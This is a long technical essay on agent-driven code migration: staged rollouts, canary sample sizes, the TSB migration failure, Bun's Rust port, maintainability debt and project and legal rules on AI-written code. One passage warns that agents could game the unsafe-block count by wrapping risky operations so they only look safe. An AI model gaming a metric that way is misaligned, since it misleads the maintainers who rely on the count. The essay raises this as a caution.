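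The team should write down in advance which conditions will stop the rollout, such as twice the usual number of errors. Otherwise, engineers who want to finish may explain away a bad result. When one of these conditions is met, software can automatically send the canary users back to the old servers, often within minutes. This works only if the old program can read everything the new one has stored.

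### How many sessions a canary needs

Suppose that a fault strikes one session in 100,000. The chance that it doesn't appear in n sessions is

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when n is about 300,000. This is the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule for reading a sample of files. On a service with a million sessions a day, a 1% canary takes 30 days to get there.

That calculation assumes that someone will recognise the fault the first time it happens. Usually the old program sometimes fails too, because of lost connections for instance, so the team has to detect a rise in the failure rate. If the old rate is p₁ and the new one is p₂, each group needs about

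n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

sessions. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally reliable (a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (the test's power). For a rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, the formula gives about 431,000 sessions in each group. The old version would fail about 431 times and the new one about 517 times. With fewer sessions, chance could too easily produce or hide a gap like that.

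The table assumes a service with a million sessions a day, a failure rate of 0.10% for the old program, and a control group the same size as the canary.

| New failure rate | Sessions in each group | Time with a 1% canary | Time with a 10% canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | about 1,100 | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes |
| 0.20% | 23,500 | 2.4 days | 5.6 hours |
| 0.15% | 78,400 | 8 days | 19 hours |
| 0.12% | 431,000 | 43 days | 4.3 days |
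| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 165 days | 16 days |

A canary that runs for an hour or two can therefore catch only a disastrous version. Comparing the canary with all the other users, instead of a control group of equal size, reduces the number of canary sessions needed from 431,000 to about 237,000, but collecting that many with a 1% canary still takes more than three weeks.

A shadow run is much more efficient at finding faults that change an answer, because it gives both versions the same requests. If the failure rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, the new program fails in an extra 0.02% of sessions, and a shadow run of 15,000 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one of those failures. The comparison must exclude harmless differences, though, or nobody will notice the real failure among them.

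The formula also applies only if the team checks the result once. If engineers check at ten evenly spaced times and stop at the first significant rise, the chance of a false alarm goes from 5% to about 19%. If they watch 20 independent measurements, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even with a single check. Statistical methods can correct for both problems. But a false alarm during a rollout may waste only a few hours, whereas missing a real fault harms users, so a team might sensibly accept more false alarms than a scientist would.

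An overall average can also hide a fault that affects a few users badly. The extra 0.02% could be one session in 5,000 spread evenly across users, or every session of one customer. Breaking the failures down by customer, operating system and region often reveals a fault concentrated in one group long before the average does. Some of the faults in Bun's stable release affected only people who used a VPN on macOS or built programs under WSL2.

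### Widening the release and retiring the old program

If the canary shows nothing wrong, the team might move to 5%, 25%, 50% and then all users. Each step adds sessions and load. A program can work for 1% of users and fail at 50% because it opens too many database connections. The team should watch processor use, queues and spare capacity, and stop if the load rises faster than the number of users. Rollback now requires enough old servers to take everyone back, so switching them off early to save money is a mistake.

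The last stage is retiring the old program. Before that, the team should check the logs for anything that still calls it, including jobs that run only once a month or once a year. After retirement, the team can correct a fault only by repairing the new program. The team should still keep a working copy of the old program with some test data, even if no user can reach it, because running it is the easiest way to find out what the correct answer was.

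### TSB moves everyone at once

The British bank TSB belonged to Lloyds until 2014, and the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers from Lloyds's systems to Proteo4UK, a new platform that Sabadell's IT company, Sabis, had built. The move didn't involve AI, and TSB was adopting a different system, not porting its own code. But TSB also had to decide whether a new program was ready for all its customers.

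TSB planned to move about five million customers to a new platform over a single weekend. ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* reports that more than 70 suppliers and 1,400 people worked on the platform. Morgan Lewis' *UK Financial Regulators Levy Nearly £50 Million in Fines* (2022) reports that the data moved successfully, but the platform soon developed faults that disrupted branches, telephone banking, the website and the mobile app. A check that every account had arrived with the right balance would have passed without revealing these faults.

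Lunn (2019), in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*, reports that as many as 1.9 million people lost access to online banking, in some cases for weeks, and that the failure cost TSB £330 million. Fraudsters took advantage of the confusion, and their attacks peaked at 70 times the normal level, according to Computer Weekly. Fitzsimons (2022), in *TSB hit with £48m fine over historic IT fiasco*, reports that TSB didn't fully resolve the problems until December.

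TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. The firm found that the platform wasn't ready for all of TSB's customers and that Sabis wasn't ready to run it. Sabis had tested only one of the two data centres, which the firm said "made it impossible to identify the problems", according to DatacenterDynamics. The firm also found that TSB had never seriously discussed whether to move everyone at once.

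TSB disputed some of the findings, including the number of defects. Tech Monitor reports that the bank counted 4,396 defects in its own analysis but treated only 98 as relevant to the migration. Slaughter and May replied that TSB had wrongly excluded whole categories. A team that stops a rollout when there are too many defects therefore has to agree beforehand on which ones count.

In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £29.75 million (*Final Notice*, 2022), and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2022). The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer. The Bank of England says he hadn't sufficiently considered whether to investigate further before assuring the board that the supplier was ready.

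If TSB had moved 1% of its customers first, it would have exposed about 52,000 people to the new platform instead of 5.2 million. This might not have revealed the whole problem, because a platform that can't support every customer may still support 1% of them. TSB would have needed several larger steps, or realistic load tests on both data centres, to find the platform's limits.

Moving in steps would also have been harder for a bank than for most websites. TSB would have had to run two platforms for months, send payments between them and train branch staff on both. A board could decide that this extra work outweighs the benefits, but it should at least compare it with the harm a failure could cause.

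### Faults that staging misses

Rare inputs, such as the date 29 February, may not appear during the rollout. The differential tests have to cover them, because waiting for users to supply them could take years.

Slow data corruption is more dangerous because it spreads without causing errors. Suppose the new program damages one in every 10,000 records it saves, and the service saves a million records a day. A 1% canary damages one record a day, which nobody is likely to notice. If the team releases to everyone after two days, the program will have damaged about 2,800 records by the time the accountants check the totals at the end of the month. Switching back to the old program stops the damage but doesn't repair those records. The team can find the damage sooner by comparing totals and a sample of stored records every day during the rollout, and can rebuild the records if it keeps a log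 of changes.

Running the canary longer or adding more users provides little evidence about security, because security holes don't show up in failure rates until somebody attacks. An attacker who finds one later can exploit it a million times in a day, so the team needs code review and fuzzing to look for these holes.

Changes to stored data can make rollback impossible. If the new program replaces a single "name" field with separate fields for first name and surname, the old program can no longer read the customer's name. Engineers avoid this by making the change in small steps:

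1. Add the new fields and leave the old one in place.
2. Have the program write to both.
3. Fill in the new fields for existing customers.
4. Have the program read the new fields.
5. Delete the old field once nobody could need to go back.

Only the last step is irreversible, as long as step 2 continues until then. In a port, it is simpler to keep the stored data as it was and improve it after the old program has been removed.

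### Keeping two versions in step

A slow rollout provides more evidence, but the team has to maintain two programs until it ends. A security fix has to reach both quickly, because publishing it for one may reveal the hole in the other to attackers. The team also has to write and test each new feature in two languages. At 20 changes a week, a 14-week rollout would require 280 pairs of changes. Agents can write the second version, but someone still has to check that the two match. If the team changes only the old program, the shadow run will start to show differences that aren't mistakes.

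Running both versions also takes extra computing power. TechRepublic reports that the Rust version of Anthropic's API uses about 70% less processor time per request than the Python version. Running both on every request would use about 130% of the original amount, and each week of delay postpones the saving. Many teams limit the burden of running both by allowing only urgent fixes until the rollout is over, which puts pressure on them to finish early.

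Microsoft's Copilot Cowork carries out multi-step office tasks, such as gathering information and preparing a document. According to Brekelmans, it went from an empty repository in January 2026 to worldwide availability in about four and a half months. The team then moved the service's runtime from Python to Rust while customers were using it.

In a service like this, a task may be half finished when the team switches versions. The simplest rule is to finish each task on the version that started it. Rollback then affects only new tasks, but the team has to keep the old version running until its last task ends. If tasks can move between versions instead, both versions must be able to read the same record of a task's progress, and the team has to test moving a task in each direction.

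Brekelmans recommends that teams test their own checks. For a release, this should include rehearsing a rollback. An untested rollback may fail when users need it, perhaps because someone has changed a password or deleted a server since the team planned it.

On the day the team merged 1,211 pull requests, testing each one in a canary large enough to detect a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% would have taken more than 500 million sessions in total. At that pace, a team has to test many merges together, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a fault. It makes sense to keep a migration out of those batches and give it its own flag, so that the team can turn off the new runtime without losing the day's other work.

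### Software that users download

The operator of a web service chooses who gets the new version, sees most failures and can switch everyone back. The makers of downloadable software have much less control, because users decide when to upgrade and some never do. The makers may also hear about a crash only if someone reports it. The maintainers of a library have even less control, because other developers build it into their own products, and only those developers can send their customers a corrected version.

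One solution is to include both versions and let users turn on the new one. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different companies' AI models, does this with its new Rust code. The Python program still checks who is calling, chooses a model and runs the customer's own additions. If the model has the setting `rust: true`, Rust code translates the request and sends it to the provider. If the Rust code raises an error, Python takes over. Each response that Rust handled carries a label, so the customer can tell which version produced it.

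This lets customers run their own canary release, one model at a time. But falling back to Python after an error doesn't help when the Rust code returns a wrong answer without raising an error. Customers should also count the fallbacks, because a request that fails in Rust and then succeeds in Python looks like a success, which can hide faults.

Bun's release went through several stages, but none was a canary release in the strict sense. Bun calls its test builds "canary", but people choose to install them, so the users aren't a random sample and their experience can't give a reliable failure rate. Their bug reports are still useful because many of them are developers who can describe a bug well. A shadow run would also have been hard, because running a user's program twice repeats everything it does, including sending any emails.

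On 17 June, 34 days after the merge, Anthropic released version 2.1.181 of Claude Code, which included the Rust version of Bun. This brought the port to people who hadn't chosen to test it. Anthropic owns both products, so it could have restored the Zig version in the next release if the port had gone badly. Sumner reports that the median startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Prisma, a database company, also launched a public test of its hosting service on the Rust version.

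The Claude Code release is encouraging evidence, but Sumner doesn't give the number of sessions or compare crash rates, so outsiders can't calculate how large a rise in failures it rules out. All those users were also running the same application, which uses only some of Bun's features, so even a very large number of sessions would be little help in finding faults in the rest.

The stable version came out on 20 August, 64 days after the Claude Code release. Jarred and colleagues made it available to everyone at once, but users had to run `bun upgrade` to get it. They upgraded at different times, which spread out the rollout, and cautious companies could wait to see what others reported. Anyone who had trouble could reinstall version 1.3.14, but that was the last version in Zig, so it still had the bugs that the Rust version had fixed and users could expect no further fixes to it.

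## Whether people can maintain the migrated code

People will repair and extend the new program for years after it replaces the old one. Maintainability debt is the future work they face because the migration left code that is hard to understand or change. Some of this debt comes from awkward code, such as functions written in the style of another language. The rest comes from things nobody knows, such as why a limit is 2,048 and what fails if someone halves it. This missing knowledge is harder to notice than awkward code, which people can see and software can partly measure, because the program runs normally until someone needs to change it.

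### Naur's argument

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur explained why this knowledge matters in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory of it. Code and documents record only part of that theory. A programmer who has it can do three things:

- explain how the program relates to the real-world work it helps with;
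- explain why each part is the way it is;
- see how a new requirement fits into the existing design.

Naur's main example is a compiler whose authors handed it to another group to extend for a slightly larger language. The second group had the source code, thorough documentation and the authors' advice. Even so, several of its proposals ignored facilities that the design already offered and added patches that would have spoiled the design. The authors spotted these problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without such guidance, Naur found that the original structure was still visible but the additions had made it useless.

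Peter Naur concluded in "Programming as Theory Building" that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if it keeps running, and that documents alone can't revive it. That is too strong, since programmers do sometimes take over abandoned code and learn it. But learning it takes a long time, and goes faster if they can ask someone who knows the program.

After agents migrate a codebase, its maintainers may have nobody to ask why the code is written as it is. An agent may work out why a function must run its steps in a certain order, but that reasoning is lost when its session ends unless the agent writes it down.

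### Copying the old structure or redesigning it

A team can preserve some of its understanding of a program by transliterating it. Sumner did this with Bun, partly so that his colleagues could still maintain it. His example is a function that decides what happens when a program declares the same name twice. The Zig and Rust versions test the same conditions in the same order, and both include the same comment explaining why TypeScript lets an import share a name with something else in the file. A programmer who knew the Zig function could probably find their way around the Rust one in minutes. The Zig files were also still in the repository for reference at the time of the merge, according to *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*.

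The disadvantage is that the new code keeps the old design. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* argues that Rust's benefits depend on organising a program around which part owns each piece of data. Code translated directly from C++ or Zig wasn't organised that way, so it tends to need unsafe blocks or extra bookkeeping. On this view, translation is the easy part, and the long re-engineering comes after it. The auditing model in SWE Refactor Bench rejected transliterated ports for similar reasons. Bun's port was also longer than the original, with 982,554 lines of Rust compared with 710,139 of Zig.

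A redesign can make the program much smaller. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes how a team at JP Morgan used a language model to port Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, from Rust to Python. The team told the model to write natural Python and split the program's large central component into smaller ones. The port reduced the code from 648,000 lines to 41,000. At 400 lines an hour, one person could read the Python version in about 100 hours, compared with 1,620 for the original.

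The two versions performed similarly. The Python agent solved 59 of 80 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the Rust agent solved 56. On Terminal-Bench, the Rust agent scored slightly higher, with 47.5% against 42.5%. But these benchmarks test typical jobs, so they could miss a rarely used option that the port lacks. Some of the reduction in size may come from such omissions.

The JP Morgan team also has to keep up with OpenAI's changes to the Rust version. Software extracts each change, a model translates the affected modules, and the team runs the benchmarks again. This is easier when the parts of the two versions correspond, so a team that expects to follow another program for years has a reason to limit how much it redesigns.

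The choice between transliteration and redesign should depend largely on who will maintain the result. Transliteration is most useful when people who know the old program are staying. If they have already left, there is little familiarity to preserve, so a redesign loses less.

Bun had less of this advantage than Sumner's argument suggests. RedMonk's *What Bun Can Tell Us About AI, Open Source and Anthropic* (2026) identified about seven people who worked for Bun's company before Anthropic bought it. By June 2026 at least four had left or stopped contributing, and another had gone from 745 commits before the purchase to one afterwards. RedMonk cautions that these changes may have nothing to do with AI. Sumner said in May that the team hadn't typed code for many months, so agents had probably written some of the Zig code too.

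Sumner planned to transliterate the Zig code into Rust first, then make it more like ordinary Rust after version 1.4. That order lets the team compare each improvement with a version that already works. But each improvement makes the code less like the Zig version, so remembering the Zig code helps less. The team therefore needs to learn the Rust code while it still resembles the Zig code.

### Bun's 13,000 uses of "unsafe"

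The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* lists the operations that Rust allows only in unsafe blocks, including following a raw memory address and calling unsafe functions. The `unsafe` keyword also marks the code to check first when investigating a memory error.

In July 2026 Bun's Rust code contained about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword. Sumner says unsafe blocks make up about 4% of the code, though his line counts (27,000 of 780,000) come to 3.5%. Piirainen takes the number of uses as a sign that the port failed to deliver memory safety, which was its purpose. Bitfield Consulting presumes that somebody will have to check or clean up all these blocks. At five minutes each, that would take one person 27 weeks.

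Sumner defends the `unsafe` blocks by pointing out that 78% of them are a single line, such as a call to a C library. Bun can't avoid `unsafe` entirely, because about a fifth of its own code is C++ and it depends on large C and C++ libraries. Most of the underlying risk also existed before the port. The old Zig code had the same kinds of operations, but Zig has no `unsafe` keyword to mark them.

But many of the single-line unsafe blocks are avoidable. A week after the merge, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI agents produced, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay. If 78% of the blocks were single lines then too, only about 2,900 were longer, so more than 6,000 of the removable blocks were single lines. The audit's estimate is rough, since the agents judged individual blocks only for the four most common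 patterns.

The audit also found functions that were labelled safe but weren't. Rust lets programmers call a function labelled safe without taking any precautions, so new code could cause a memory error even if it contains no unsafe block. The audit recommends fixing these functions first, even though this wouldn't reduce the count.

The count is a poor target for agents because they could reduce it by moving a risky operation into a wrapper that only hides the danger. The audit does not treat such a wrapper as a repair.

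The number of unsafe blocks fell slowly at first. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* puts it above 14,000 just before the merge, when agents made 255 commits in a campaign to remove them. It was 13,365 on 21 May and about 13,000 on 8 July. At the rate between those two dates, removing 9,300 would take more than three years. That rate is a weak guide to the later pace, because the July figure is rounded and Sumner had put off most of the refactoring until after the release. Bun's commit log also shows small clean-ups after the port, such as removing unsafe text conversions that the program didn't need.

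### Experiments on changing code written with AI

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI help is harder for someone else to change. The two-phase experiment had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional programmers.

1. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a Java web application, 39 of them with an AI assistant and 37 without.
2. In the second, 75 other people each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

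People who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to change it, compared with 173 minutes for people who received code written without AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so this difference could easily be chance, and AI-assisted code could still be moderately harder to change. The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly either.

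These results are reassuring about awkward code, at least for small changes, but they are much weaker evidence about missing knowledge, because everyone in the second phase worked on a stranger's code and couldn't question its author, whether or not that author had used AI. In a company, colleagues can usually ask whoever wrote the code, but they lose that option when agents port it.

The experiment also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. The median AI-assisted solution added only 123 lines, which its author could easily have read.

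Quality scores can also fail to reflect excess code. One participant who relied heavily on AI submitted 10,788 added lines, against a maximum of 660 among those who worked without it. About 90% of the added lines were comments, tests and a large ready-made library. The submission still got the second-highest score of the first phase, because the score is an average over the code and doesn't fall as the amount grows.

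Longer studies of real projects are more worrying. Borg and colleagues summarise one by He and colleagues (2026), which followed 806 GitHub projects and estimated the effects of adopting the AI code editor Cursor. Development sped up considerably, but the code became more complex and automatic checkers found substantially more problems in it. Most of this was ordinary development, so the results may not apply to ports, which start from a finished design.

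In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 programmers complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, then take a quiz on it. Those who had an AI assistant for the tasks scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster at the tasks. Participants who asked it for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who just had it write the code.

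The programmers took the quiz right after a short task, so the results can't show what people remember months later. They had also worked with the code they were asked about, while a maintainer who joins after a port may never have seen most of the migrated code.

### Upkeep by agents

Bun's developers already rely on agents for most of the maintenance. According to RedMonk, bots sometimes made over half of the project's commits as early as August 2025, and their share later peaked above 80%. Such a high share is very unusual. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind widely used software and found declared AI involvement in 5.32% of commits in July 2026, up from 0.48% the previous August. The real share is probably higher, since many programmers don't declare their use of AI.

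According to *Live coding session with Boris Cherny and Jarred Sumner*, jc-aiwiki.pages.dev's notes on a talk by Sumner, when a user reports a bug, an agent called robobun tries to reproduce it and then opens a pull request with a fix. It doesn't automatically build the features that users request, because Sumner wants people to decide what belongs in Bun.

In mid-August 2026, Piirainen counted 15,800 commits by Robobun in a month. Another bot made 1,600, so together they made about 22 times as many as Sumner. RedMonk's figures support the general picture, but the commit counts are weak evidence of how fast Bun itself was changing. Piirainen doesn't say how many of the commits reached the main branch, and many may have been attempts that nobody merged.

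Piirainen also reports more than 5,000 open pull requests for Bun, compared with 441 for React. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence. The port was number 30412, and the release notes by Jarred and colleagues three months later cite number 36747, so people and agents had opened more than 6,300 issues and pull requests in that time, or about 60 a day. That makes Piirainen's figure plausible, but the numbering doesn't show how many were pull requests or how many remained open.

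One person would need 21 weeks to look through 5,000 pull requests at ten minutes each. The port did not necessarily cause the backlog. *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a machine-learning library, also received many more pull requests than before, and that merges did not keep pace. The post suggests that many of the pull requests were poor and that reviewers had no spare time even before the increase. Agents' unmerged drafts do not harm users, but reviewers can miss a volunteer's good fix among thousands of them.

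People learn a program largely by repairing it, so a bigger worry is that maintainers will get little practice if agents find the bugs, write the fixes and review them. They may then be unable to step in when the agents fail or a supplier withdraws a model. Bun's supplier is also its owner, so the team is unlikely to lose access, but most companies don't have that protection. RedMonk says it is too early to tell whether Bun's team is building up "learned helplessness".

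### Whether agents can pay off the debt

Agents also make the debt easier to reduce. Few teams would pay people to rewrite 9,300 unsafe blocks, but agents can work through them in parallel while the compiler and tests reject many mistakes. *2026 W20* (2026), a weekly summary of commits, reports that Bun's developers patched 36 reachable security issues in the week of the merge. Willison quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who argues that AI can keep refining complex software until it works if people give it direction and a way to verify the result.

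Prisma, which runs a hosting service on Bun, found the Rust version easier to contribute to than the Zig version it had been patching. But its engineers say someone still needs to audit the unsafe code and rework the parts that don't follow normal Rust practice, in pieces small enough for a person to reason about.

Agents can also help people learn the code. Naur's newcomers depended on the compiler's authors for explanations, whereas a maintainer can ask an agent about any function at any time. The agent can usually work out what the code does by reading it. But unless the reason for an approach was recorded, the agent can only guess why someone chose it, and a wrong guess can sound convincing.

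Agents aren't yet reliable enough to handle every future change to a program, since even the best model in *Multi-step SWE* failed most of its chains of large changes. If they could, people would need less understanding to keep the program running, but they would still have to decide whether they want a proposed change, and for that they need to understand what the program is for.

### Checking and rebuilding understanding

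A team can test its understanding by checking for the three abilities that Naur describes. It picks 20 parts of the program at random and asks the person responsible for each part to explain what it does for users, explain why one odd-looking piece of its code is there, and repair a fault that a colleague has planted, all without using an agent. If people succeed with 14 of the 20 parts, they could probably handle between 46% and 88% of the whole program.

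Running the same test on the old program before the migration helps, because its maintainers may not have understood all of it either. A failed test also shows which part of the code to learn first. The person responsible for that part can fix its next few bugs by hand, or use an agent only to explain the code.

Records of decisions preserve some of the knowledge that would otherwise be lost when an agent's session ends. A useful record gives the choice, the reason for it and what would break if someone changed it. Someone also has to act on the record. For example, a comment marked the number that caused Bun's filename crash as a placeholder, but the number was still there after the merge.

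Bun's team deleted the rulebook and the table of lifetimes before the merge, though keeping them would have taken almost no effort. A team should also have agents record a short reason for each later repair that departs from the rules.

Clean-up needs a place in the schedule, or new features will keep displacing it. Suppose a team makes n changes a year, each would take h hours in clean code, and awkward code makes them slower by a fraction d. If the clean-up takes C hours of people's time and removes the whole slowdown, it pays for itself after

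C / (n × h × d) years

If the team makes 1,000 changes a year at three hours each, and awkward code slows that work by 20%, it adds 600 hours of work a year. Reviewing the removal of 9,300 unsafe blocks at five minutes each would take 775 hours. The team would recover that time in about 16 months if the clean-up removed the whole slowdown, but in practice it would remove only part of it. The team should therefore start with the files that people change most often and leave alone working code that nobody needs to change.

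## Who is responsible for code that nobody has fully read

When a reviewer approves an ordinary pull request, colleagues assume that the reviewer has read the change, understands it and will help repair it if it breaks. Nobody can honestly claim to have read a million-line port before merging it, and an approver can understand only its overall design and the parts somebody has studied. A team can still promise repairs if it names the people who will make them and gives them time to do so.

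### What an approval asserts

The Linux kernel project has long recorded these claims separately, in lines at the end of each proposed change that name the person making each claim. `Signed-off-by` certifies that the submitter has the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. `Tested-by` means that the named person has tested the change successfully in some environment. `Reviewed-by` means that the person has done a technical review and found the change acceptable, according to a copy of the rules on Gerrit. In May 2026 Krzysztof Kozlowski amended the kernel documentation to clarify that a reviewer is a person, so a port's agent reviewers wouldn't count.

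In the statement, the reviewer also declines to guarantee that the change will work in every situation. The statement doesn't mention reading every line, though most people would assume the reviewer had done so. For the Bun port, Sumner could truthfully have given the first two assurances, but the third would have misled anyone who assumed he had read every line.

### A statement that an approver can sign

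An approver can replace "I reviewed this" with several smaller claims that a colleague could check. The table shows a hypothetical statement of this kind for Bun on the day of the merge, though Sumner published nothing like it. Most entries follow Sumner's account, but the number of files read, the two engineers and the rehearsal are fictional.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Merge pull request 30412 into the main branch. This does not approve a release. |
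| Read by a person | The rulebook and the lifetime table, in full. 20 of the 1,448 translated files beside their Zig originals: about 14,000 lines, or 1.4% of the diff (list attached). |
| Reviewed only by agents | The rest of the translation. We don't know what share of defects the agents miss. |
| Tested | The full test suite passed on six platforms in build 54202, with no tests skipped or deleted. |
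| Unknown | Behaviour that the tests don't cover. Whether more than 13,000 unsafe blocks are sound. Security review and continuous parser fuzzing are still to come. |
| On call | Engineer A for crashes and memory faults, engineer B for everything else, until 30 days after the stable release. |
| Reversal | Revert the merge, which either engineer may order. Engineer B rehearsed this on 13 May. Features that colleagues add in Rust after the merge would have to be redone in Zig. |

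A colleague can check an entry by opening the listed files or looking up the build, so a false one is fairly easy to catch. The "unknown" row is probably the most useful because it shows a manager what to ask for before the release.

Teams could easily turn this into a form they copy from one migration to the next. A second person's signature would help, especially if that person first reruns a test or reads two of the files. Bun's pull request had no second signature on record.

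### What Linux, LLVM and Zig demand

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding `Signed-off-by` lines because only people can legally certify a contribution. It also requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review.

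Under the guidelines, contributors should also name their tools, explain how they tested the change and include their prompts or a summary of them. For a port, that would mean submitting the rulebook, which Bun's team deleted just before the merge.

Until October 2026 the kernel's rules also required an `Assisted-by` line on changes made with AI. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 recent commits had one, although developers are thought to use AI much more widely. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it. At a meeting in Prague on 8 October, the kernel's maintainers agreed to drop the rule.

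Linux maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a change, but they want this explained in the cover letter that introduces it, according to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), therefore overstates what changed. LPAR objects that nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI wrote a defective line. This matters more for the thousands of small repairs that follow a wholesale migration than for the migration itself, where one note can cover the whole change.

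In July, one kernel developer suggested grading the label by how much the AI did. The last grade was "everything and I have no clue what any in here does", which would accurately describe much of a port that nobody has fully read. Brauner (2026) replied that the maintainers of each part of the kernel should set its rule.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes any ban on AI but expects developers to understand what they are doing. In October he submitted a series of ten patches that Claude Code had written under his direction. He had run the benchmarks himself and the agent had reviewed its own code, but other reviewers found a race condition, a bug that depends on the order in which two things happen. Torvalds then handed the work to a developer who knew the problem well. The reviewers found the bug because the series was short enough for them to examine.

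LLVM, a set of compiler components that Rust and many other languages use, requires contributors to read and review all generated code before asking anyone else to. Contributors must also label the code and be able to answer questions about it. The project adopted the rule after a rise in poor AI-assisted contributions during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Its maintainers call a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than it is worth to the project. At 400 lines an hour each, the submitter and one reviewer would need a total of about 5,040 hours to read a port the size of Bun's.

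LLVM also bans agents that act in its repositories without human approval. Bun's robobun, which opens pull requests by itself, would break that rule. LLVM has made one exception, for a bot that maintains some build files, and will consider others case by case, so a team proposing a migration could ask for one.

Zig's *Code of Conduct* forbids AI-generated code and prose, and even using AI to find bugs or translate comments. A contributor may not submit an agent's port even after reading every line of it. The rule covers only Zig's own spaces, so Bun could use agents to write Zig code and to modify its own copy of the Zig compiler. Willison reports that one such change made Bun compile four times as fast, and that Bun didn't plan to offer it to Zig because of the ban.

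| Project | What the submitter must do | Prospects for an agent-written migration |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Review, understand and defend all the code, and sign off personally | Only in pieces that people have read |
| LLVM | Read and review all the code, label it and answer questions | Only in pieces that people have read, or by special exception |
| Zig | Use no AI | None |

All three projects protect reviewers from work that other people generate with little effort. A company that migrates its own program pays for the review and repairs itself, so it could reasonably accept more unread code than a volunteer project would. The mistakes may still harm its customers, who had no say in the decision.

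### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main legal duties fall on the company that supplies the software, whether people or AI wrote it. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers most software products supplied commercially there. The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test its security regularly and keep technical records. It must also fix vulnerabilities during a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

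Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. These deadlines give a team that has just replaced a million lines of code a strong reason to decide in advance who is on call.

A product already on the market before December 2027 is subject to the full rules only if its manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the product's intended purpose. A port keeps the same purpose, but replacing all the code could easily affect security, so a careful manufacturer would repeat the risk assessment. Open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that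 builds it into a commercial product must exercise due diligence in checking it.

The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) lets people claim compensation for injury, or for lost property or private data, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, even when supplied as an online service.

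A company could therefore be liable for a defect even if its engineers had read every line, and leaving code unread doesn't make it liable unless the code causes harm. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence would be hard to make for a mistake like Bun's misuse of `debug_assert!`, which many Rust programmers would recognise. The directive doesn't cover business losses. Liability for those depends on contracts and other law, and records of careful testing may help the company defend itself.

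Saying nothing about the risks isn't safe for a company, even though its lawyers may dislike a signed list of unknowns because a court can order the company to disclose it. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a written risk assessment. A court must also presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

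Aviation is much stricter. European and US regulators accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. At its highest level, for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, developers must meet 71 objectives. They have to link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and someone independent has to verify that the code meets its detailed requirements.

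The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the software lets a system operate only if the aircraft is on the ground and the brakes are ready. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false while the other is true. A large test suite from the old program wouldn't satisfy the standard unless the team could trace its tests to the requirements and achieve this coverage on the new code. An agent could do much of the work, but its output would need the same verification as a person's unless the team had qualified the agent as a reliable tool, which would be very difficult.

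### Whether agent code is like compiler output

Some people ask why programmers should read an agent's code when they rarely read the machine code a compiler produces. Torvalds made a similar comparison when he suggested, sarcastically, that a project that bans AI should also ban compilers and make everyone write assembly code. He was defending the use of a tool and still expects developers to understand their work, so his remark doesn't support merging code that nobody has read.

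A compiler normally produces the same machine code from the same source code and settings. If its developers fix a bug, users can remove every instance by recompiling their programs. Rerunning an agent is less dependable because its next translation may contain new mistakes.

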